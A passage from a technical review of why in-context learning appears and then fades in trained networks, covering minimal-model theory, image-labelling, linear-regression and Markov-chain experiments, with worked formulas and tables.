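The finite total is evidence against the idea that Nguyen and Reddy's network learns ICL because it lacks the capacity to memorise the dataset. If it did, part of the loss would remain forever and the total would keep growing. Their MLP had enough capacity but memorised too slowly. They accept that capacity might still matter in other networks. The data can also keep the total growing. If pair frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, rare pairs that the network hasn't memorised dominate the loss.

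The measured exponent leads to a prediction. ICL takes a time proportional to N to form, and it has a time proportional to K^0.7 in which to do so. The two are equal at a threshold of

K\* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43.

In the original transformer, the researchers varied both N and K and found an exponent of about 1.41. Based on the 0.7, doubling the context length should multiply the threshold by about 2.69, and the fitted exponent gives 2.66. This agreement is impressive because the researchers got the 0.7 from separate MLPs that had no context and didn't adjust it to fit the threshold.

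The researchers also tested the theory's predictions for individual runs. The time to acquire ICL depends exponentially on β₀, so a few unlucky starting points should lead to very long waits. Across about 100 seeds per context length, the waiting times did have a long tail, and the median grew in proportion to N, as it also did in a two-layer transformer. Of about 250 runs close to the threshold, with K at 9,666, most either acquired ICL fairly early or never did. Someone who ran only two or three seeds near such a threshold could easily conclude that ICL always forms or that it never does.

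A less obvious prediction is that ICL is harder to acquire when every context has equal numbers of positive and negative labels. If a context happens to contain 55 positive labels and 45 negative ones, the query is slightly more likely to be positive, because the researchers drew it from the items in the context. Even completely unfocused attention can exploit this imbalance by averaging all the labels. This increases w, and once w is positive, β starts to change. Nguyen and Reddy removed the cue by giving every context exactly 50 of each label. As predicted, many more runs failed to acquire ICL, and the threshold K\* rose greatly.

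The bursty image-labelling sequences also lack this cue, because they contain equal numbers of labels for the query's class and the distractor class. Something else must have started ICL there. It may have been help from a developing rival strategy, an effect that Singh and colleagues found and that the minimal model leaves out. In the minimal model, memory can only slow ICL down, so ICL should form fastest on data that can't be memorised. But in the two-layer image-labelling model, such data left ICL stuck on a plateau.

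### Which circuit wins in a two-layer model

Musat and colleagues analysed a two-layer model with a true induction circuit and found the same kind of competition. In their formula, the gradient that remains for ICL after the model has memorised the usual pairs is the share of queries that memory gets wrong. This share plays the same role as c₁, for a memory that is perfect on some queries and useless on the others.

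They also proved that burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context of mostly distractors, the ICL gradient is about b times as large as with a single appearance, because each copy provides the same evidence and the distractors cancel out on average. For example, if the model answers 90% of queries from memory, the ICL gradient falls to a tenth of its full size, and showing the relevant pair three times would raise it to about three tenths.

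But in image-labelling data, memory can answer every query. Repeated examples multiply the gradient for ICL, so they can help ICL form before memory is complete but can't supply a gradient once it has fallen to zero. This fits the order of events in the 2023 models, which saw three matching drawings in every sequence and still lost ICL.

To check which weights supported ICL and which supported memory, Musat and colleagues removed everything from a trained model except chosen directions in its weights. They then scored the model on queries it could answer only through ICL and on queries it could answer only from memory.

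| Directions they kept | Accuracy on ICL queries | Accuracy on memory queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 77% | 22% |
| The three ICL directions | 75% | 10% |
| The one memory direction | 1% | 99% |

Removing any one of the three ICL directions reduced ICL accuracy to 5% or less, so the circuit needs all three. The most surprising result is the 22% accuracy on queries that called for memory, because the model had memorised the pairs almost perfectly. It probably failed because the induction head kept copying something from a context that didn't contain the answer.

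Nguyen and Reddy predicted this kind of interference. When the context contains no copy of the query, a sharply focused head attends to whichever item is most similar and confidently reports its label, which is wrong half the time. They derived an approximate relation for the period after ICL forms:

loss on the IWL test ≈ −½ × ln(loss on the ICL test).

An ICL loss of 0.01 then implies an IWL loss of about 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 of a model that guesses. The transformer's losses closely followed the predicted curve.

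This is another reason why a model that has memorised well can still score low on the IWL test. It also means that when IWL scores rise as ICL fades, some of the rise may come from ICL interfering less rather than from new memorising. Nobody has separated these two effects in the 12-layer image-labelling models.

In their three-layer model with competing induction circuits, the circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own weights started out large. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need large starting weights in both circuits. The researchers suggested that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 was holding back the third circuit, in layers 1 and 3.

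The run behind the table lasted only 250 steps of plain gradient descent, and nine in ten of its tokens were rare ones that the model couldn't memorise, so it doesn't test whether ICL would later fade.

### How a penalty on attention makes ICL fade

In the minimal model, ICL is permanent unless something pushes it down. Memory reduces the benefit of increasing w but gives no reason to decrease it, so w continues to grow, ever more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy therefore added an L2 penalty on w. Once ICL has formed, the loss is approximately

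L ≈ c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2.

The first term is the prediction loss. It contains c₃, the average of e^(−φ), where φ is the MLP's logit in favour of the right label. This average starts at about 1, when the MLP has learned nothing, and falls as the MLP memorises. The second term is the penalty, with strength λ.

Training pushes w to the point where the slope of L with respect to w is zero:

−c₃e^(−w) + λw = 0, so we^w = c₃/λ.

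The function that solves this equation is the Lambert function W, defined so that W(x) × e^W(x) = x. The solution is

w = W(c₃/λ).

W(x) increases with x, so w falls as memory improves. The MLP changes slowly enough for w to stay close to this value throughout. The table gives an example with λ = 0.001. Its last column shows what the MLP's logit would be if it were the same for every pair.

| c₃ | c₃/λ | Context's logit, w | Memory's logit, φ |
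|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.39 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.75 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 6.9 |

The formula comes from an approximation for large w and β, so the values in the last two rows are only indicative, but the trend is clear. A large w incurs a large penalty, which is worthwhile only while the model needs the context. As the model comes to predict the same answers from memory, the benefit of a large w shrinks while the penalty for it stays the same.

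The last two columns also suggest why ICL appears to fade at different times on different tests. On a flipped-label test, the context pushes the answer one way with strength w and memory pushes the other way with strength φ. The context is stronger in the second row, but memory is stronger in the third, where w is still well above zero. A model can therefore stop following its context on familiar items while retaining a weakened ability to use it.

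Nguyen and Reddy also found transience in the full one-layer transformer, provided that they penalised the attention layer more heavily than the MLP. They varied the weight decay on attention and counted ICL as fading once its accuracy dropped from at least 99% to 90%. Stronger decay made ICL fade sooner, and the strongest settings prevented it from forming. With weak decay, ICL formed and did not decline before the runs ended.

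### The conflict over regularisation

These results seem to contradict the 2023 image-labelling experiments, in which a moderate L2 penalty on all the weights preserved ICL. Nguyen and Reddy called the earlier results puzzling and pointed out that a single penalty on a complex network may affect several circuits at once in ways that are hard to separate.

The two findings are compatible if what matters is which circuit the penalty burdens more. A small extension of the formula shows how this could work. Suppose that memory has a cost too, and that raising its logit φ for every pair adds κφ²/2 to the loss. Training then minimises

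e^(−(φ + w)) + λw²/2 + κφ²/2.

At the minimum, the slopes for w and φ are both zero. This requires λw and κφ to equal the same quantity, e^(−(φ + w)), and therefore to equal each other. The context then supplies a fraction

κ / (κ + λ)

of the total logit. If only attention carries a penalty, κ is zero and the context ends up supplying nothing, which is Nguyen and Reddy's case. If memory costs nine times as much as attention, the context supplies 90% of the logit, and it does so permanently. A uniform penalty could have this effect if, as Singh and colleagues inferred in 2023, ICL needs smaller weights than memory.

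The 2023 runs that penalised one part of the network at a time suggest the same thing, since a penalty on the MLP layers preserved ICL much better than one on the attention layers. But ICL also faded without any penalty, so its decline under the attention penalty isn't evidence that the penalty caused it. Showing causation would require evidence that ICL fades sooner with the attention penalty than with no penalty.

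The biggest gap in this reconciliation is that it doesn't explain why the image-labelling models of 2023 lost ICL without a penalty. The minimal model keeps ICL when λ and κ are both zero, so something other than a penalty must have made the image-labelling models rely on memory. An obvious difference is that Nguyen and Reddy's query is always an exact copy of an item in the context, while the image-labelling models usually had to match different drawings. When Singh and colleagues made the drawings identical, ICL lasted in those models too. Imperfect matching may therefore have the same effect in the image-labelling models as the attention penalty has in the minimal model.

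The formula also does not explain the 2023 results under the strongest penalties. In the formula, w falls only when memory improves, but in those runs ICL rose and then fell even though the models never scored above zero on the IWL test.

The rule is also hard to apply when the two strategies rely on the same weights. The small image-labelling model of 2025 had no MLP layers and stored its associations in its attention heads, so a penalty on attention would hinder both strategies. Even in a model with an MLP, the output of attention may pass through it, so a penalty on the MLP could slow both memorising and ICL. To predict a penalty's effect, one would first have to measure how much each strategy relies on the weights that the penalty shrinks.

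### Relying on the more accurate predictor

The 2024 study by Chan and colleagues starts from accuracy instead of speed. Their theoretical model contains two predictors and a selector:

prediction = α × (memory's prediction) + (1 − α) × (context's prediction).

The memory predictor uses only the query and learns a separate answer for each query. The context predictor is the label-averaging predictor introduced earlier with the imperfect-match hypothesis. The selector α is between 0 and 1 and can vary between inputs.

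The two predictors have different strengths. Memory starts badly but improves without limit if each item always has the same label. With C possible labels, after n appearances of an item as the query, memory can bring its error down to about

((C − 1)/2) × ln(n)/n,

leaving out smaller terms. The context predictor is useful even for items the model has never seen, but more data can't bring its error below its floor.

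The researchers plotted an example with ten possible labels and eight context pairs. If five of the eight pairs have the wrong label, as in the image-labelling sequences, the context predictor's error can't fall below about 0.19 with their settings. The predicted error for memory drops below that after the item has appeared about 110 times. If only one pair has the wrong label, the limit is about 0.028, and the error for memory drops below it after about 1,100 appearances.

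This explains why ICL is most useful for rare classes. An item that accounts for a fifth of all queries appears 110 times in the first 550, so memory takes over almost at once. An item that accounts for one query in a thousand takes 110,000 queries to appear 110 times, and until then the model does better using the context. The selector chooses separately for each input, so a model can answer common items from memory while answering rare ones from context, as some of the 2022 models did. If training continues for long enough, the rare items also appear often enough for memory to take over.

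A real model has no direct access to its error on new data, so Chan and colleagues had to show that training could produce a good selector. They argue that each training example is new to the model until the model has learned from it, so the loss measured just before that is a fair test of that error. They proved that if each part learns by a suitable gradient method, the average loss approaches that of the best choice of predictor for each input.

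In this proof, each predictor learns only from its own errors. This is the main disagreement with Nguyen and Reddy, whose model trains both parts on the error of their combined answer. There, good memory can prevent ICL from forming at all. In the model of Chan and colleagues, memory can make ICL unnecessary but can't stop the context predictor from improving.

To test the theory, the researchers trained two-layer transformers on artificial data in which 90% of the contexts contained an example of the query's class. To gauge how hard each strategy was, they also trained a memory-only model with only irrelevant contexts and a context-only model with only relevant ones. They tested the main model with shifted labels, so that context and memory gave different answers. As they enlarged the training set, the memory-only model caught up with the context-only one, and the main model lost ICL at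 about the same point. It lost ICL on common classes sooner than on rare ones.

Most of these comparisons are between models trained on different amounts of data and don't directly show an ability fading during one run, so they support the link between accuracy and strategy more strongly than a particular account of the timing. A recurrent network showed the same general trends, so the theory may apply beyond transformers. The recurrent networks of 2022 never learned to use their context, but they had to find the right pair among eight, while this one was given only one.

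Accuracy also depends on how reliable the labels are. Suppose there are two labels, and each item has its usual label 90% of the time. If the item gets the same label in the context as in the answer, the context is always right and memory is wrong 10% of the time. If each appearance gets its label independently, the two agree only when both are usual or both are unusual:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Copying from the context is then wrong 18% of the time, while memory is still wrong only 10%. Label noise therefore favours ICL only when the context labels have the same error as the answer. Bratulić and colleagues met this condition in the experiment in which they changed the context labels along with the answer.

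The selector is the least certain part of the theory. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a small transformer that could have formed a similar mechanism, a gate that controls whether the model retrieves an answer from its context. The gate appeared only when the training data penalised retrieval in some sequences. In the bursty image-labelling data, using the context always gives the right answer, so training would put little pressure on a model to form such a gate. Models trained on that data are better described as gradually shifting what their heads attend to, as in the small model of 2025, than as switching between two complete predictors.

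### When both predictors can be right

The theory makes no clear prediction when the model can answer every query from either context or memory, which is the case that made transience surprising. Chan and colleagues studied this case by training on ten million examples with noiseless inputs and contexts that always contained the query's class. They ran one experiment on artificial vectors and one on Omniglot characters, each for millions of steps.

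ICL persisted with the artificial vectors. It weakened with Omniglot after a few million steps but never disappeared, which the researchers considered broadly consistent with the 2023 findings.

The two experiments differ in the number of context items as well as the type of input. The artificial contexts contained one labelled item, always from the query's class, so the model could copy its label without matching anything. The Omniglot contexts had two items, and the model had to work out which one was relevant. ICL lasted in the artificial experiment, where the model couldn't pick the wrong label. The theory would predict this if matching errors limit the context predictor.

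A proper test would measure which predictor is more accurate in each case. The researchers explained that this is very hard because even a transformer trained only on relevant contexts may learn to answer from memory, so its accuracy isn't a reliable measure of ICL. Without an independent measurement, one can too easily conclude that whichever strategy survived was more accurate.

The noisy Omniglot runs, in which ICL faded although the memory-only model never did better than the context-only one, are harder to explain with the account based on accuracy. The account based on speed explains them more easily because it doesn't require memory to become more accurate than context. Memory only has to reduce the loss enough that the remaining benefit of attention no longer outweighs the penalty for using it. It is unclear whether such a penalty applied in those runs.

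### Memorising addresses in Gemini Nano

Chan and colleagues also tested their idea on Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters that Google introduced in 2023. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where a person lives. Four used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn in Kingston, and four used invented ones, such as Trrrrqe in Qtbnaaa. The questions gave no other information, so the model had to memorise the answers. It learned all four real pairs and two of the invented ones.

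The researchers then added a conflicting statement before each question, placing the person in an invented city called Kjheergg. The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times, while the fine-tuned model did so four times. The fine-tuned model's other answers were the memorised city twice and a garbled name, "Kxxh" or "Kjee", twice.

The pattern fits the theory in one respect, since the model followed the context for both pairs it had failed to memorise but for only two of the six it had learned. Even when its answer didn't change, the memorised city was usually more probable than in the original model. But these are only eight questions about a single invented city. When the statement named Toronto, the fine-tuned model followed the context for all but one person, for whom it answered Warsaw. The garbled names also suggest that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to copy an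 unfamiliar word, as well as giving it a competing answer.

Chan and colleagues concluded that ICL can be transient even in real language models. That conclusion goes further than their Gemini experiment supports. The fine-tuning questions could be answered only from memory, so a drift towards memory is unsurprising. In the image-labelling models, by contrast, ICL faded on data where it gave the right answer every time. The Gemini experiment shows that a few memorised facts can override information in the prompt, but not that a language model would lose ICL while training on text where the context remains useful.

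## Linear regression: a general method gives way to memorised tasks

In linear regression, unlike in the image-labelling experiments, researchers have exact formulas for the best general method and the best method based on memorised tasks. They can therefore compare the two strategies directly and prove that memorising gives the lower training loss, so it is unsurprising that transformers trained on this task often end up memorising. It is harder to explain why many first learn a general method that fits the training data less well, and why some keep it.

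### Two ideal predictors

Each training sequence consists of pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule. The input x is a list of D random numbers, and the rule w is a list of D weights. The target is

y = w · x + noise,

where w · x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the results. In most of these experiments, D is 8 and a sequence has 16 pairs. The model predicts each y from the pairs before it, so it makes its first prediction with no examples and its last with 15. Training minimises the average squared error.

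Before training, the researchers draw M rules from a normal distribution, where M is the task diversity. Every training sequence uses one of these rules with new inputs and noise, so the model can memorise the rules but not whole sequences. To test whether it can also learn an unfamiliar rule from context, the researchers give it new rules from the same normal distribution.

The best predictor for new rules is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden rule as

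ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X is a table with one row for each example input, y is the list of their targets, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. Without σ²I, the formula would give the ordinary least-squares fit. This term pulls the estimate towards zero, which matters most when there are few examples. The M training rules don't appear in the formula, so ridge regression works just as well on rules that never occurred in training.

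The best predictor for the training rules has the name dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. It is a weighted average of those rules,

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M,

in which each weight pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²). Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that rule i makes on the examples in the context, so rules that fit the examples well dominate the average.

dMMSE has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution. To minimise squared error, a model should average the possible answers, weighting each by its probability given the context. All M rules are equally common in training, so by Bayes' theorem a rule's probability is proportional to how likely it makes the observed targets. With normally distributed noise, this gives exactly the weights in dMMSE. Ridge regression is the same kind of average, but over every rule that could be drawn from the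 normal distribution. It therefore gives some weight to rules that never occur in training, which makes it less accurate than dMMSE for any finite M, although the gap shrinks as M grows.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose D is 1, σ² is 0.25, and training used only two rules, w = 2 and w = −1. For simplicity, every example has x = 1 and happens to have no noise.

| Hidden rule | Examples in the context | Ridge estimate | dMMSE estimate |
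|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (used in training) | 1 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 2 (used in training) | 4 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 1 (new) | 1 | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| 1 (new) | 4 | 0.94 | 2.00 |

dMMSE needs only one example to identify the training rule. When the examples come from the new rule, its estimate goes to the nearest training rule, and more examples don't correct it.

Both predictors use the context, so memorising here is closer to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the hybrid strategy in the image-labelling models, than to pure memory. In-context learning (ICL) can fade for rules that weren't in the training set.

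### The first signs of forgetting

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences and varied M, the number of training rules. With up to about 64 rules, the transformer's errors closely matched those of dMMSE. With more rules, it did better than dMMSE on new rules but worse on the training rules, so it did not minimise its training loss.

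The researchers also found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Training on more sequences brought the model's predictions closer to dMMSE below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. The threshold was the same whether they added sequences by using larger batches or more steps.

Those results compare finished models, but Raventós and colleagues also followed a smaller model during training. With up to 1,024 rules, its predictions came closest to ridge regression partway through the run and then moved away. The time taken to reach this closest point grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of rules, so quadrupling the rules about doubled the time. With more than 1,024 rules, the model was still getting closer to ridge regression when training ended after 2 million steps.

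Weight decay lowered the threshold, so models could learn the general method from fewer rules. This agrees with the effect of a moderate penalty in the image-labelling experiments. But adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold, whereas widening the residual stream made ICL last longer in the image-labelling models. Extra width probably helps a model memorise in both cases, but in regression memorising is also guaranteed to give a lower training loss, which may be why extra capacity raised the threshold there.

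Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) found the forgetting in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, while testing whether transformers behave like a Bayesian predictor, an ideal model that has learned its training distribution perfectly. The transformers often did. A 12-layer transformer trained on a mixture of two families of linear rules made almost exactly the same errors as the ideal predictor, however many examples it had seen. The researchers also collected the model's predictions for several inputs and solved for w to recover the rule it was implicitly using. This rule matched the ideal estimate.

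One of the exceptions was that transformers learned to generalise to a large set of tasks early in training but later lost this ability. Panwar and colleagues called this surprising but analysed it only briefly.

### Approaching ridge regression and leaving it

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the change in detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their main model had two layers and 2.65 million parameters. They trained it separately with values of M from 1 to 32,768, and once with a new rule for every sequence, which makes M infinite. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences per step and no weight decay.

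| Number of training rules, M | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | The model went straight to dMMSE |
| 6 and 8 | It moved partway towards ridge regression, then to dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | It approached ridge regression, then left it for dMMSE |
| 182 and 256 | It approached ridge regression, then ended between the two |
| 362 or more | It reached ridge regression and stayed there |

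The threshold of a few hundred rules is far below the one Raventós and colleagues found, but the two studies used different architectures, noise levels and batch sizes, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Other tasks, including those built from Markov chains, also have thresholds.

Nguyen and Reddy's speed-based theory relies on a weight penalty to make ICL fade, but these runs had none. In linear regression, ICL can fade without a penalty because dMMSE has a lower loss than the general method.

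With more rules, the turning point came later. Error on new rules was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules, at step 9,200 with 64 and at step 14,700 with 128. But the researchers were steadily raising the learning rate, so later steps changed the weights more. Step 14,700 is less than six times as far into training as step 2,570, but the sum of the learning rates up to that point was about 33 times as large. More rules therefore delayed the change, but we can't tell from these timings by how much in general.

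Every model started from the same initial weights, and each value of M had one run. This makes the models easy to compare but leaves the effect of other initial weights unknown. The researchers found the same pattern in three smaller architectures.

To follow the whole course of training, Carroll and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. They gave every saved checkpoint the same 512 sequences, all from a rule that was in every training set, and recorded the checkpoint's 16 predictions for each sequence. Each checkpoint became a point with these 8,192 predictions as its coordinates, and each training run became a path. PCA reduced the paths to two dimensions.

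The first dimension mostly tracked training progress. The second corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and dMMSE, even though the researchers hadn't included either formula in the analysis. Models trained on few rules went directly to dMMSE. As M increased, their paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning back, and once M was large enough, they went to ridge regression and stayed there. The difference came mainly from predictions made after two, three or four examples, when the examples are too few to determine an eight-number rule and prior knowledge of the training rules helps most.

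PCA can mislead here because even random drift tends to produce smooth curves with turning points. The two dimensions also captured only 27.5% of the variation. Carroll and colleagues trusted the turning points because they coincided with the rise in error on new rules, an independent measure.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Panwar and colleagues speculated that transformers learn the general method first because training favours simple solutions. But a fixed preference for simplicity wouldn't explain why they later switch to dMMSE, and dMMSE's lower loss wouldn't explain why they don't learn it first. Carroll and colleagues proposed that the balance between simplicity and accuracy changes during training.

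They took this idea from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights can produce the same behaviour. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner that considers all possible weights at once. After n training samples, this learner prefers whichever solution has the lower value of

n × loss + LLC × ln(n),

leaving out smaller terms. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the data. LLC stands for local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that works roughly as a count of the parameters a solution effectively uses. If many weights can change with almost no effect on the loss, the solution has a low LLC, because it doesn't need those weights to have exact values.

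The loss is weighted by n and complexity by ln(n), which grows much more slowly. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 20 higher.

| Samples, n | Cost of the simple solution's extra loss, 0.01 × n | Cost of the accurate solution's extra complexity, 20 × ln(n) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
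| 100,000 | 1,000 | 230 | Accurate |

The preference switches at about 19,800 samples. If the loss gap is only 0.005, the switch comes more than twice as late, at about 42,600. Doubling the complexity gap would have the same effect, since the timing depends only on the ratio of the two gaps.

This may explain the effect of M. With very few rules, dMMSE is more accurate and simpler than ridge regression, so there is no reason to learn ridge regression first. With more rules, dMMSE becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. The transformer then learns ridge regression first and switches to dMMSE later, and each increase in M delays the switch.

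The researchers tested whether the two gaps change this way. They calculated the losses of the ideal predictors and confirmed that the gap between them shrinks as M grows. To estimate a trained model's LLC, they repeatedly nudged its weights at random, keeping the weights near their trained values and the loss low, and measured the average rise in loss. A larger rise means a higher LLC.

For models that ended at dMMSE, the estimated LLC increased with M at first and passed the LLC of the ridge solution at around the values of M where transience began, as the explanation requires. But it levelled off above 32 rules, although a model that stores more rules should be more complex. Carroll and colleagues suggested that these models might not have learned dMMSE completely. Between 32 and 128 rules, the shrinking loss gap could still delay the switch to dMMSE, but the LLC estimates support growing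 complexity only up to about 32 rules.

LLC estimates made during training were also mixed. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC jumped at about the time the model began to stop behaving like ridge regression, which is consistent with a move to a more complex solution. For larger intermediate values, the jump was faint or absent. All the models became less complex late in training, which may have hidden the jump.

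Even perfect estimates would leave a gap in the argument, because the formula applies to Bayesian learning and the transformers learned by gradient descent. The researchers treat the trade-off as a guide to what an unknown principle of gradient training might look like. The simple form of the trade-off also doesn't explain grokking, because in grokking the network moves to a simpler solution.

### Why some models keep the general method

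The trade-off predicts that dMMSE will always replace ridge regression eventually, because its loss is lower for every finite M. Yet the models trained on 362 or more rules showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression.

Too little training on each rule may be part of the reason the models above the threshold did not turn away from ridge regression, but it seems unlikely to be the whole reason, at least just above the threshold. The model with 362 rules had seen each rule about 424,000 times by the end of the run, while the models with 16 to 256 rules turned away after seeing each rule between about 73,000 and 165,000 times.

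Limited capacity is another possibility. Switching from ridge regression to dMMSE lowers a model's loss only if the model can approximate dMMSE well enough. Storing 362 rules takes only 2,896 numbers, few compared with the model's 2.65 million parameters, but the model must also compare every rule with the context and average the results. The smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play some part.

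Carroll and colleagues also considered that the models might lose their ability to change. In an earlier study of similar transformers, many weights had shrunk to almost zero late in training. The threshold roughly coincided with the general fall in LLC, so it might have been hard for a model to start memorising if it had not begun by then. Or gradient training may differ from Bayesian learning in a way that makes the switch impossible. The researchers had no firm evidence for any of these explanations and left the question open.

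### The general method as unfinished memorisation

In the trade-off account, ridge regression (the general method) and dMMSE (the memorising one) are competing solutions. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* gives an underfitting account instead, in which ridge regression is a rough version of dMMSE.

The argument begins with kernel regression, which learns only how to combine a fixed set of features. The paper breaks dMMSE down into polynomials of increasing degree in the numbers that make up the context. Kernel regression learns the low-degree parts first.

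The simplest part applies the average training rule to the query input, whatever the examples are. The next important part has degree three:

(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_L x_L) · x_query,

multiplied by a constant. With random inputs of this kind, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches the hidden rule w as the number of examples L grows. This part therefore estimates the rule from the context and applies it to the query, and it works whether or not the rule occurred in training. For long contexts, ridge regression comes close to the same formula.

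The higher-degree parts depend on finer statistics of the training rules, such as skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance, so these finer statistics don't help with new rules. But a finite set of M rules is never perfectly normal, and a model must learn its irregularities to memorise it. On this account, a model first learns the average rule, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the details of its training set.

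A network with a fixed random first layer, trained on eight rules in four dimensions, went through all three phases. Its error on new rules was lowest after roughly a million sequences and rose again after about 10 million. The network had no attention heads, so transience doesn't require them.

The account also changes what task diversity means. More rules help because a larger random set looks more like a normal distribution, but a small set can be chosen to match that distribution's mean and covariance. In one run, the researchers used only four rules in three dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in every direction. The network learned to handle new rules almost perfectly and still hadn't memorised the four after about 800 million sequences.

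A more relevant test used 12-layer transformers, which learn their own features. The researchers trained them on different sets of 256 rules with the same mean and covariance. With an ordinary random set, the transformer approached ridge regression and then memorised the rules. With a symmetrical set whose kurtosis was reduced to 30% of its original value, it began memorising later. When the researchers removed the kurtosis almost entirely, the model kept the general method until training ended after 300,000 steps.

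Symmetry also removes skewness, so the symmetrical sets differ from the ordinary set in more than one statistic. The two symmetrical sets give cleaner evidence that kurtosis matters. Every set had 256 rules, so the number of rules alone can't explain the difference. The trade-off account could still fit if removing kurtosis reduced the advantage of dMMSE on the training rules or made it more complex to learn, but nobody has estimated the LLC of these models.

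The polynomial theory has limits. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the degree-three part recovers only 64% of the hidden rule on average, so a transformer that closely matches ridge regression must have learned more. The theory also predicts that any finite set of rules will eventually be memorised, so it explains a long delay in memorisation better than a permanent threshold. It covers only linear rules with normally distributed inputs. In the image-labelling task, ICL can answer every training sequence correctly, so it is less clear that ICL is an unfinished version of memory there.

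### Recovering the general method after it fades

If memorising only adds detail to the general method, removing that detail should restore the general method. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. Fisher information measures how strongly a model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Averaged over many inputs, it is high for weight changes that affect the outputs for most inputs and low for changes that affect only a few. Memorised details should therefore lie mainly along directions in weight space with low Fisher information.

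The researchers removed these directions from one layer at a time, keeping only the part of its weights along the directions with the highest Fisher information. In an image classifier that had memorised 500 images of random noise, keeping about 45 directions in the first layer left accuracy on real photographs close to its maximum but reduced accuracy on the noise images from 100% to below 30%.

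They then trained small three-block transformers on linear regression with few training rules and no noise. The models first improved on new rules, then got worse on them as they memorised the training rules. Removing the low-Fisher directions from the second block's MLP layer made the models worse on the training rules but clearly better on new ones, closing about half the gap to the best performance they could have reached if training had stopped early. Doing the same to any other layer made the models worse on both.

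The researchers didn't retrain the models, so the weights must still have contained much of what the general method needs. At least part of the decline happened because memorised components interfered with the method, not because the models lost it. Their location also fits the 2023 finding that penalising the MLP layers helped the image-labelling models keep ICL.

The other half of the gap is harder to interpret. Training may have destroyed part of the general method, or the procedure may have removed useful weights along with those that stored memorised tasks. Bernstein and colleagues edited each layer separately, so they could also have missed memorised tasks stored across several layers.

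Their result fits both accounts of why the general method comes first. A model could contain a separate general solution that memory has overridden, or removing the finer details of the memorising solution could leave a rough version that happens to generalise. The result also doesn't show that ICL can be recovered wherever it fades. In the two-layer image-labelling transformer, layer 1 had stopped passing on the information about earlier drawings that ICL requires, so removing the stored associations might not restore ICL.

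## Markov chains and modular arithmetic: how the number of training tasks decides the outcome

Transformers trained on Markov chains can also learn a general method and then replace it with a memorising one. Researchers have traced the circuits behind both methods in this setting. The number of chains in the training data affects whether the general method appears and how long it lasts.

Suppose a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before, has three states and tends to cycle from A to B to C and back to A. It moves forwards 80% of the time, moves backwards 10% of the time and stays put the other 10%. A second chain is the same except that it cycles in reverse. A model trained on only these two chains sees

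A B C A B C A

and has to predict the next state. The table compares four ways of doing this. Its last column is for a long sequence from a new chain, in which each state repeats 80% of the time.

| Method | Probability of B after A B C A B C A | Probability of A after A in the new chain |
|---|---|---|
| Count the states | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Count the transitions | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Recognise the chain from its states | 0.45 | 0.10 |
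| Recognise the chain from its transitions | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Correct answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |

B makes up two of the seven states, so counting states gives 0.29. B followed A both times, but counting transitions gives 0.6 instead of 1 because the formula adds one to the count of each possible transition.

The other two methods use stored probabilities from the training chains. Both chains visit A, B and C equally often, so a model that uses only state frequencies can't distinguish them and has to average them. The six transitions in this sequence identify the chain, because they are about 262,000 times as likely under the first chain as under the second.

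Recognising a chain from its transitions is the best method for the training chains, since a short sequence is enough to find the exact probabilities. But it fails on the new chain however long the sequence is, because neither stored chain tends to repeat a state. Counting transitions needs more data but works for any chain.

### Which method a model uses

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found all four methods in two-layer transformers. They trained the models on between 4 and 2,048 random chains, each with ten states. Each training sequence was 512 states long, and a run lasted about 108,000 steps.

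One test shuffled the states in the model's context to find out whether it used transitions. Shuffling changes the transitions but not how often each state occurs, so it should worsen predictions only if the model relies on transitions. Another test gave the model sequences from new chains to find out whether it used stored chains. This test checked whether the model's predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains it had never seen.

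They also calculated which mixture of the four methods best matched a model's predictions on the training chains. The mixtures fitted almost perfectly and predicted how well the model would do on new chains at each stage of training, although the researchers had fitted them only to the training chains.

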